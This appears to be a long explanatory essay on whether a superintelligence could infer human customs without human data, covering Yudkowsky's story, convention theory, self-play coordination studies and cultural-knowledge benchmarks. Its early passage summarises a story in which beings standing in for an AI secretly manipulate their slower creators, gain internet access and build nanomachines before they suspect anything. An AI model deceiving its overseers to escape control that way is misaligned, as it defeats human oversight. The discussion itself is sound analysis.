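Collins would not expect a machine to understand people unless it had grown up in a family. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very little evidence to work out how the world operates. If he is right, and the same is true of human society, a powerful AI might understand us after observing us only briefly. Engineers would then gain little by keeping human data out of its training.

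### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued for this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star a second, and each change carries one bit of information. The first message contains about 4.2 million bits, and more follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists work out that the messages are pictures of objects moving in five dimensions, and they find many of the laws behind the motion. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings from another universe. Humanity studies their psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet, and is building nanomachines in their world before they suspect anything.

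The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

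A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the pictures could not support such a conclusion. The physicist grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, its shifting markings suggest a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. But later frames add less and less, and none shows why the apple falls. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might push or pull on everything in the same way. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some ten trillion trillion times heavier than anything in the picture, so a reasoner that favours simple theories would rank it low.

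A second apple would not help, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the two apples attract each other. To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160 kg ball and a case that kept out draughts. In the same post, titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, asks them to look for relativity there, and then reveals that both are computer graphics made with code that contains neither theory of gravity.

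The two writers are partly addressing different claims. Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be among the hypotheses, which is plausible because its equations are short and a mind with enough time could write down every short theory. titotal is right that a list of hypotheses is not yet knowledge. The mind would still need the right kind of observations to narrow the list.

The humans in the story learn about the senders' signals because the senders try to teach them the word "rock" by moving objects and repeating gestures. The story therefore doesn't show anyone deducing a custom from nothing.

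### Left or right

Even if Yudkowsky is entirely right about physics, customs pose a different problem. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so any falling object is evidence about them. A rule such as driving on the left holds only where people follow it. An apple falls the same way in London and in Paris, so watching it fall can't show which side of the road people drive on in either city.

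The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such practices in his 1969 book *Convention*. He began with situations in which people want to coordinate their actions and can do so in more than one way. In the table below, you and another driver approach each other on a narrow road. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
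|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes, keeping left and keeping right, are stable because neither driver would gain by switching alone. On Lewis's account, keeping left is a convention in a population if its members keep left, expect one another to do so, and prefer to do so as long as the others do, but would prefer to keep right if the others kept right. This must also be common knowledge, so that each driver knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The drivers don't need to have made an agreement, since precedent is enough to align their expectations.

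A newcomer who knows everything in the table still can't tell which side of the road to use. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from it for keeping left is an equally good argument for keeping right. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the table contains nothing further to discover, but anyone could learn the answer by watching the road for a minute.

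On real roads, left and right are not perfectly interchangeable, because most people are right-handed. One popular theory holds that riders used to keep left so that their sword arm faced strangers. But right-handers are the majority everywhere, while Britain and Japan drive on the left and France and Brazil on the right. Handedness can't explain why these countries differ, so explaining the difference requires their separate histories.

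### Forty customs

In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how much observation a reasoner needs. For example, a society might have 40 customs with two possible forms each, such as driving on the left or the right, or guests taking off their shoes or leaving them on. If the customs are independent and both forms of each are equally likely, then all 2⁴⁰ possible societies (about 1.1 trillion) are equally likely.

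Each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the possible societies on average, a limit that Yudkowsky accepts in his story. Ten well-chosen questions leave about 1.07 billion societies, and it takes 40 to leave just one. Any reasoner therefore needs at least 40 bits of observation to identify the right society. Without any, it would guess about 20 of the 40 customs correctly, and its chance of getting them all right would be one in 1.1 trillion.

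Forty bits is only enough to store five letters of plain English text, and a single photograph of a street might be enough to identify a dozen customs. So Yudkowsky has a point about how little information a good reasoner would need. But that information has to be about the customs in question. titotal observes that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records little more of use than a Game Boy camera would. Similarly, a superintelligence could watch a year of film of falling apples and still not know which side of the road to use.

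Real customs are often connected, which helps a good reasoner a lot. Suppose half of all societies are formal and half are informal. Each of the 40 customs has a 90 per cent chance of taking its formal version in a formal society and a 10 per cent chance in an informal one. A visitor who hears strangers address one another by title can then make a reasonable guess about the customs for shoes. The table gives the chance that a perfect reasoner correctly predicts a custom it has not yet observed.

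| Customs observed so far | If customs are independent | If customs are connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 89% |
| Any larger number | 50% | Below 90% |

After observing three customs, the visitor can correctly infer most of the other 37. It will still get four or five wrong, because even a thoroughly formal society has exceptions, and the visitor can't tell from the other customs which ones they are.

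The general limit is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of uncertainty that comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. If p is the probability of each possible society, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible societies. For 1.1 trillion equally likely ones, H is exactly 40 bits. In the connected case it is about 19.8. One bit settles whether the society is formal, and each of the 40 customs adds 0.47 of a bit for the possibility that it is an exception. A perfect reasoner could therefore manage with about 20 yes-or-no answers on average, half of what it needed before, by asking about several customs at once. A poor reasoner would need more. No reasoner, however intelligent, could bring the average below the entropy.

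Connections between customs did not help the visitor before its first observation, as the top row of the table shows. The visitor also has to know that the connections exist. People know that formal manners tend to go together because they have met or read about many societies. An AI that had read about thousands of societies could learn the customs of an unfamiliar one from far fewer observations, but only because it had observed other people earlier.

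### What reasoning can supply

Some features of human life follow from more basic facts. Human infants can't feed themselves for years, so any lasting society must have some way to look after them. When people want more of something than there is, they need some way to settle who gets it, even if only by fighting. Corpses rot, so the living have to do something with them. Such constraints reduce the number of possible societies, and a better reasoner would find more constraints than we have.

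But most constraints leave several options open. People bury their dead, burn them or leave them for vultures, and each method disposes of the body. The Earth's motion sets the length of the day and the year, so an AI that knew the Earth's orbit could predict that farmers would follow the seasons. It could not deduce a seven-day week, because neither astronomy nor farming requires one. The French revolutionaries introduced a ten-day week in 1793.

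The system also needs a source for the basic facts. If it had never observed a human, it wouldn't know that our infants are helpless or that we sleep at night. It might infer some facts from its equipment. A webcam records red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and a clever system might guess this from the three numbers attached to each pixel. But such guesses can be wrong. The people in Yudkowsky's story see that the message comes in groups of four and at first conclude that the senders see four basic colours, but the groups turn out to mean something else.

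### Cooks who collide

Researchers can test this reasoning with self-play, which produces skilled agents that have never encountered a person. Self-play works very well in games like AlphaZero's, where one side's gain is the other's loss. With enough computation, self-play in these games leads to a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. A human opponent's strange move usually helps the program, but in a cooperative game a strange move hurts both players.

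*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in small groups of AI agents, and others to work with a program that imitated people, built from recordings of humans playing together.

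Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation of people did better than both other types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those types in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents relied on everyone going in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a given part of the job. The human players had no such rule, so agent and human kept colliding until the human gave way. As in the example of the two drivers, there were two solutions, and the agents had settled on one. They could not have worked out from the kitchen alone that people would not share it.

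The advantage of human data was modest. Human players learned to work around the agents' habits, so the self-play agents performed better than they had in simulations. Carroll and colleagues also excluded games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance. They had also trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and suggested that an agent that had to cope with any kitchen might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, closer to those people use.

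Later work partly supports that suggestion. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) prepared an agent for a range of conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of their four agents whose average score with people was higher than what the people achieved with an expert human partner.

The most recent study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used self-play to train a set of agents across a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. These agents developed different habits. In one situation, for example, some tended to carry their onion to the left, while others tended to put it straight into the nearest pot. The researchers then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them, including half-trained versions that still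 cooked badly. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which meant anticipating what its partner would do. When 73 people played with it in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptable.

This agent did very well with people and had no human data, but it isn't a counterexample to the forty-customs argument, because it observed its partner during the game. Zhang and colleagues could read a rough estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and with AI partners the estimate improved as the game went on. The agent had learned how to pick up a partner's habits within a 200-step game, rather than deducing what people do in kitchens. None of the rival methods used human data either, so the study doesn't show whether recordings of people would have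 helped further.

In a simpler task from the same study, two agents earned a reward only if both went to the same one of two places and stayed there. Agents that had practised only with themselves formed private conventions, even though they had practised in many layouts. When both the layout and the partner were unfamiliar, they scored about half as much as the new agent.

A partner's tastes are even harder to deduce than a partner's route. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a hypothetical player who dislikes onions and sets out to make tomato soup, even though that takes many more moves.

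In the paper's example, an agent whose training partners had made only onion soup spoils the player's plan. The agent could not have learned from the game's rewards that the player disliked onions, but the player's first trip to the tomatoes was a strong hint.

### Diplomacy without human examples

A kitchen has few conventions, so an adaptable agent can learn them quickly. Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, has many more. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack, but the support works only if it exactly matches the move the other player makes. In the "no-press" version researchers used, players may not talk, so they have to cooperate by reading one another's moves.

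In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78 per cent, so it clearly had no trouble finding good moves. The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one agent of one kind among six of another. An agent as good as the rest would score one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that had learned from human games.

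| The one agent | The six others | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. The two versions of DORA had the same design and training method, and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Yet each played badly among copies of the other. Human mistakes or a lack of skill can't easily explain this. More likely, each training run had settled into its own way of playing, as two countries might settle on driving on different sides of the road.

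The following year the team tried to keep self-play close to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built agents called Diplodocus, which in training maximised

u − λD

Here u is the agent's expected score in the game, and D measures how far its choice of moves departs from that of a model that imitates people, with zero meaning that the two agree. λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from human practice. The agent plays much like a person when λ is large and mostly pursues the score when λ is small. During training, the agents modeled players as having different values of λ, but in the actual games they used a small λ for their own play.

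Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, placing one agent among six humans each time. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent and came first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, though the margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. DORA averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd. That result was mediocre rather than disastrous, so DORA's tactical skill seems to have made up for some of its ignorance of human habits.

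The 2022 paper argues that in cooperative games self-play can't guarantee good results with people "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Its clearest example is that self-taught agents would almost certainly not end up speaking English. This is the argument from the left-right table on a larger scale, and it seems right about what training without people can provide. But DORA could not study its opponents over a long series of games and change its habits to suit them. A more capable system could, and the cooking experiments suggest that it would.

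### How a population picks a name

The Diplomacy agents developed their conventions during training, where the process is hard to observe. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) watched conventions form among language models. Each population had 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two agents picked at random each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its own last five rounds. The researchers didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a larger population.

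With all four models the researchers tried, the whole population ended up using a single letter. Three of the models reached agreement within about 15 rounds per agent, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent had tried to establish a common letter, since the rules rewarded it only for matching its current partner.

When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because each agent already tended to pick it. Someone who had studied a single agent could have predicted this without observing the population. When the agents had only ten letters to choose from, not including A, they settled on different letters in different runs, though some letters came up more often than others.

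Those preferences did not always show in individual agents. Copies of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant bias among the ten letters in their first choice, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues traced the effect in a version with only two letters, where the agents began without a measurable preference. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match. By the third round, the agents were treating the two letters differently. After one pair of failures, they chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Such small differences grew as the agents kept playing.

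These agents had all learned from human text, so the study can't show what minds without any culture would do. It does give some reason to doubt that customs are pure chance. A reasoner with a detailed model of a group's members might predict their conventions better than chance, even where the members seem indifferent. But it would have to observe them to build that model, and in most cases it could still only estimate how likely each convention was.

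A correct forecast can also become wrong later. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these agents, everybody else switched. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. An observer who learned the old convention and stopped watching before the switch would be wrong about which letter the population now used.

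### A model that stopped reading in 1913

A language model whose training text ends at a fixed date is in that position. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent came from books in Harvard's library, and the rest included parliamentary debates, Old Bailey trials and Royal Society papers. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, so it learns in much the same way as an ordinary language model.

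To keep 20th-century ideas out, the researchers accepted a modern model's sample answers only if every word came from an old source passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They also removed library stamps, web addresses and other later additions from the scanned pages.

To test the model, Luo and colleagues took historical events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked it what each event was and when it happened. A correct answer had to give the year and at least one accurate detail that was not in the question. The better of the two versions they had trained to answer questions got about 36 of 576 events up to 1913 right (6.2 per cent), and about one of 1,168 later events. On a looser standard that did not require the year, it got 20.3 per cent of the earlier events right and 0.6 per cent of the later ones.

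The model also assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events. Before it was further trained to answer questions, it needed on average 1.24 bits to encode each byte (roughly one letter) of text about events up to 1913, and 1.60 bits for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise.

The exceptions are the most revealing. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The researchers found a likely source in a series on American mineral resources, which began in 1882 and had slipped through the filter because the catalogue gave only that first date. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a late volume of a congressional journal that started in 1789. In both cases, the model seems to have learned about later events from texts included in its training data by accident.

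Learning ability matters as well. TypewriterLM missed most of the events that its books could have covered. When the researchers asked it what "matches" meant, it talked about matching things in competition and did not mention the kind that light fires, which had been in use for decades by 1913. Talkie, a larger historical model with more training text and a cutoff of 1930, knew far more about the past, recalling 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff. Under the same strict standard, it recalled none of the events after 1930.

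Neither model is close to superintelligent, and the questions tested recall, not forecasting. A much better reasoner with the same books could have anticipated some of the following century. Many people in 1913 expected a European war, and the spread of cars was easy to predict. Luo and colleagues mention another use for such models, the "Einstein test", which checks whether an AI that knows only what scientists knew in Einstein's day can arrive at general relativity. A sufficiently good reasoner might pass, since Einstein completed the theory in 1915. But nothing in Harvard's library in 1913 would have let it predict that Swedish drivers would switch from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967.

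## What language models know about cultures and places

TypewriterLM had almost no information about the decades after the last of its training books. Ordinary language models are similarly weak on some places, because some societies have published far more about themselves than others. A model's training data will include many accounts of Thanksgiving dinner in America, but perhaps only a few of what it means to an Igbo family in Nigeria when a kola nut breaks into five pieces. If cultural knowledge came with general ability, newer and larger models would be much more accurate about the kola nut than older ones, and the gap in accuracy between well and poorly documented societies would shrink.

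### Recognising an answer and giving one

BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of everyday knowledge, includes a question about what snack schoolchildren in a given country most often eat. Reference books don't settle this, so the researchers asked people who live there. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and region, including Basque in the Basque Country and Tamil in Sri Lanka. For each new combination, at least five local speakers answered the questions without using search engines or chatbots. The researchers then held a competition in which 62 teams submitted final entries.

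The competition had two formats. In the multiple-choice format, each of the four options reflected a different country or region, and the correct one was the answer that most of the local speakers had given. In the short-answer format, the model wrote its own answer, and a program checked whether it matched one that a local speaker had given, ignoring small differences such as accent marks.

For comparison, Ousidhoum and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with simple instructions. It averaged 92.7 per cent on multiple choice but only 59.5 per cent on short answers. Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. If GPT-4.1 could answer 59.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, a quarter of its guesses would be right and it would score about 70 per cent (59.5 + 40.5/4).

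Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the options. A model that can't name the usual snack in Morocco may still be able to rule out three of the four options because they belong to other countries. The short-answer format, however, understates what models know, because strict matching rejects some good answers. When one team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points.

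*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) shows a much larger difference between the formats. The researchers worked with native speakers of Igbo, a language with roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, to write 296 questions, and asked each one in both formats. One question concerns a proverb about sharing. It means that resources go first to the extended family and then to the nuclear family. One wrong option is that everyone must get an equal individual portion, whatever their place in the family, which Uzor and colleagues call a "Western default". Other wrong options substitute Yoruba or Hausa customs, or stereotypes about Africa as a whole.

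Someone who had never heard the proverb might still reject the option about equal portions, because it sounds more like a political slogan than a traditional saying. The results suggest that the options often revealed the answer. Even LLaMA 3 8B Lite, a small model, answered 96.8 per cent of the English questions correctly.

In the open format, models had to explain the answer in two to four sentences, and a native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, chose the right option 97.2 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0 per cent for choosing the right option and 2.3 per cent for explaining it. Size did not help much, since GPT-OSS 120B, the largest openly available model in the study, gave fully correct explanations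 only 3.4 per cent of the time.

These models were old by October 2026, and only one person graded the explanations. The open questions were also harder because they asked what people do and why. A model could know the right answer as a fact but lack the interpretive understanding to explain it. Even so, 2.3 per cent is far too low for anyone to treat a score of 87 on multiple choice as a measure of what a model knows.

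The models explained the customs poorly mainly because they had not learned them in English or Igbo, rather than because of trouble with the language. GPT-4o mini got full marks for the quality of its language, and for six of the eight models, knowledge scores did not change significantly when the questions were in Igbo instead of English. Gemini's average knowledge score, however, rose from 0.24 out of 2 when everything was in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo, so it must have learned some things that did not show up in its answers to English questions.

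### France, Morocco and Iraq

GPT-4.1's averages in the SemEval competition hide large differences between countries. The table shows some of its scores. The multiple-choice questions were all in English.

| Region | Multiple choice | Short answers in the local language | Short answers in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 97.4% | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | 89.0% | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | 94.3% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
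| Basque Country | 93.2% | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland | 91.1% | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Morocco | 84.9% | 31.2% | 43.4% |

GPT-4.1 scored much higher on Ireland in English than in Irish, so its low score in Irish reflects its command of the language more than its knowledge of the country. Morocco's score also improved in English but was still 24 points below France's, so language can't explain the whole difference.

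The ranking doesn't simply follow how much text each country has published. In English, GPT-4.1 did slightly better on Egypt than on Japan, which has surely produced far more text. Exact matching may partly explain Japan's lower score, because Japanese foods often have several English names. Questions are also harder when people in a country disagree about the answer. If five Moroccans name five different snacks, a sixth Moroccan may not match any of them.

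Results from newer models don't clearly show whether the difference is shrinking. The winning short-answer team used GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and gave it a library of documents about each region to consult. It averaged 59.5 per cent, the same as GPT-4.1 without the documents. In English, it scored higher than GPT-4.1 on Morocco (47.8 per cent) and lower on France (64.0 per cent), which narrowed the difference between the two countries from 24 points to 16. The documents may have caused this, since another team found that such documents improved results for less well-represented cultures but sometimes lowered them for Britain and the United States.

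Comparisons with the original 2024 questions are even less reliable, because those questions have been public for two years. Some teams got perfect scores on the old questions about China and nearly perfect scores on the ones about Ethiopia and Algeria. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained some newer models on the benchmark. A model that memorised the answers would seem to have caught up on Ethiopia without learning anything else about it.

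*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, July 2026) tested models closer to the current frontier. The researchers, from the company Perle AI, had expert native speakers write 70 questions about Egypt and 33 about Iraq, some on culture and others on dialect. The same experts graded the answers by adding points for each thing a correct answer should contain, subtracting points for each error, and dividing the total by the maximum number of points. A confident wrong answer could therefore score below zero.

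One question was what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. Iraqis name the notes after their colours, red and green. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, missed both names and gave the word for "quarter", which means 250 dinars, as the name of the 25,000 note. It also attributed the naming custom to inflation after 2003. It scored −26 out of a possible 37, or about −70 per cent.

| Model | Egyptian culture | Egyptian dialect | Iraqi culture | Iraqi dialect |
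|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 17% | 32% |
| Muse Spark | 64% | 73% | −23% | −23% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19% | 8% | −9% | −8% |

All three models scored much higher on Egypt than on Iraq, but Abdoli and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in knowledge, because the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones. The scores are also a poor measure of how much the models know overall, because the experts had tested each question on a model beforehand and revised or dropped any that it answered perfectly.

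Comparing models on the same questions is safer. Muse Spark scored nearly as high as Gemini on Egyptian culture but 40 points lower on Iraqi culture. Only 15 questions covered Iraqi culture, so a few terrible answers could account for much of that gap. Still, the result is some evidence that two models with similar knowledge of one Arab country can differ widely in their knowledge of another.

OpenAI built a benchmark to track such knowledge over time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts helped create its 2,278 questions, which are in 12 languages and cover subjects from temple architecture to sport. A model grades each answer against a list of points the experts wrote. OpenAI reported that its models had improved significantly on Indian languages but still had much room to improve.

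That improvement is hard to interpret. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had failed, so those models were bound to score badly. A later model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps in it would score higher. Each language also has its own questions, so OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages, and the benchmark can't show whether Odia has been catching up with Hindi.

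### The colour of a pumpkin

Sometimes a model has cultural knowledge but doesn't use it. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it said orange. It said green when the question mentioned Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, where they tried to measure how often such lapses occur.

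One study tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as whether George or Sergey is a more likely name "here". In one version, the question was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and did not name a country. In the other, it was in English but began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". Most models did more than 10 percentage points better when the prompt named the country, and in one case the difference was 68 points. The difference was smaller for larger models, falling from 35 points to 22 between two sizes of Gemma 2 and from 37 to 20 between two sizes of Llama 3.1.

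Weak Bengali or Turkish could have caused some of these failures, since the two versions were in different languages. But Veselovsky and colleagues also tried adding a single word to the question in the local language, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency. For a Japanese speaker, it might be "omakase", a meal that the chef chooses. The word didn't answer the question, but adding it greatly reduced the difference. So in most cases, the models had understood the language well enough and lacked only a cue about which place the question concerned.

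An experiment on one model's internal workings gives better evidence that the knowledge was already there. As a language model processes a question, each layer of its network turns the text into a long list of numbers. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded these numbers for questions that led the model to give local answers and for matching questions that did not. They then calculated the difference between the two averages:

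v = (average with local context) − (average without it)

When the model processed a new question, the researchers added αv to its numbers, where α sets the strength of the effect. The model then tended to give local answers, even though nobody had mentioned the country. A v calculated from questions about names also worked for questions about cities. Preliminary evidence suggested that a single v could move a model towards whichever culture matched the language of the question. Such a v can't contain the names of Turkish and Russian cities, so the model must have stored those names elsewhere.

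Naming the country in the prompt made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, whereas with v the stories were as varied as before and less stereotyped. However, the evidence covers only fairly easy knowledge, such as that Sergey is a more likely name in Russia than George. It doesn't show whether the models have learned how Russians choose names.

A more recent study, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026), tests whether models notice clues that come up naturally in conversation. It uses units of measurement because each country has a correct answer. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, then show the model a picture and ask what the temperature is. The model should answer 40°C to this user and 104°F to an American.

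To do this, it has to combine two things it knows. If X is the conversation, B is a possible home country and y is an answer, then

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

where the sum runs over the possible countries. The last term is how likely the user is to come from each country, and the term before it is how likely each answer is for someone from there. If the clues make France 90 per cent likely and America 10 per cent likely, a model that knows both countries' units should answer in Celsius about 90 per cent of the time.

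The researchers created 4,992 conversations covering ten countries, most of them about units or prices. When asked directly where the user came from, the best models were right about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. But the models used the right unit much less often. This difference was smaller for most models when the user stated their country, but Llama 3.2 still often failed to connect the country with its units.

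When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right unit at least as often as they identified the country. Instructions like this can't teach a model that France uses Celsius, so these models must already have known it. Small models still made many mistakes. As in the pumpkin study, larger models were better at using what they knew. The tests left out the most capable commercial systems, so the problem may be smaller in those systems.

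A model sometimes has good reason not to use its cultural knowledge. A person who writes in Japanese, for example, may live in Ohio. GPT-4o refused to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities when the prompt didn't name the country, which Veselovsky and colleagues interpret as a safeguard against cultural bias. A human guide might also ask where someone lives before guessing.

These experiments suggest a way to distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. If a model gets the answer right once someone names the country or asks it to reason step by step, it already had the knowledge. If it still fails, it probably lacks the knowledge, although a better prompt might produce the answer. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a professor or a widow from one of two Igbo states. One small model improved by about 10 points on multiple choice, but the others gained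 little or got worse.

General ability appears to help more with using knowledge than with acquiring it. The larger models in both studies needed fewer reminders, which makes sense because connecting a French shop to degrees Celsius takes reasoning. But a model can learn the Iraqi names for banknotes only from Iraqis or from somebody who has listened to them.

### Maps inside a model

Geography is easier to test than customs because places have coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and recorded the numbers inside the network. They then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that would give each place's latitude and longitude. The formula they found also worked fairly well for places they had not used to find it, and better for larger models. Nobody had given the models a map, so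 they must have learned the layout of the world from text.

It was unclear at first whether the models used this layout or merely contained it. In *More than Correlation*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) altered similar internal representations in two smaller models. This changed how well the models predicted words and performed a task that depended on location, which suggests that they used these representations.

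A map of this kind contains little social knowledge. A model can place Fez in northern Morocco without knowing when people there eat dinner. Models' knowledge of basic facts about countries is also uneven. *WorldBench* (2024), by Mazda Moayeri, Elham Tabassi and Soheil Feizi, tested 20 models on national statistics published by the World Bank. The models' errors were about 1.5 times as large for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America.

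*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), by Rohin Manvi and colleagues, describes another problem. The researchers asked models to rate places around the world. Some ratings, such as those of population density, agreed quite well with actual figures. But the models also rated residents of poorer places, especially in Africa, as less intelligent, less moral and less attractive. No fact about a place could justify such ratings, so the models had presumably learned people's prejudices along with geographical facts. All these models are now old, and newer ones may refuse to answer such questions.

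### Whether the tests measure culture

Naitian Zhou, David Bamman and Isaac Bleaman argue in *Culture is not trivia* (2025) that research of this kind lacks a good theory of what culture is. It measures whatever is easy to count, usually facts about countries. But grouping people by country hides differences within each one, and a fixed list of answers goes out of date as customs change. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of culture by country is narrower than the one anthropologists use, and say they chose it to keep the work manageable.

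Such tests can also carry one country's assumptions into another. Uzor and colleagues point out that the original BLEnD asks what the main Thanksgiving dish is in northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Ousidhoum and colleagues extended the benchmark mostly by translating its existing questions, although local speakers could reply that a question didn't apply to them. A list of questions made this way can easily leave out what matters most in a society, because nobody from elsewhere thought to ask about it.

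The criticism is sound, but it applies much more to high scores than to low ones. A model may know a country's usual school snack without understanding its children at all, but a model that doesn't know what Iraqis call their banknotes lacks even factual knowledge of that part of their lives.

In *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to test something subtler than knowledge of facts. They asked 18 models to tell from the style of a film title or advertising slogan whether it came from mainland China or Hong Kong. *Sleepless in Seattle*, for example, kept almost the same title in mainland China but became "The Sky of Destiny" in Hong Kong. The best models were right about 80 per cent of the time for titles, where guessing would be right about half the time, and about 83 per cent for slogans. People scored about 90 per cent for titles and 93 per cent for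 slogans.

Wang and colleagues examined how models represented the texts and found that recognition of Hong Kong style depended mainly on particular words, with little sign that the models captured how the phrases were put together. A model designed for Cantonese, the main language of Hong Kong, did worse than most of the general ones, labelling nearly all the slogans as mainland Chinese.

Researchers who test longer writing must decide who should grade it. A story set in Bangladesh might send its hero to a coffee shop when a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. One set in Indonesia might describe jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, although the scent makes Indonesians think of funerals and ceremonies. These examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find such mistakes. A fact-checker would miss them because they are not false statements.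 *JuICE* calls them "thick" errors, after Geertz's thick description.

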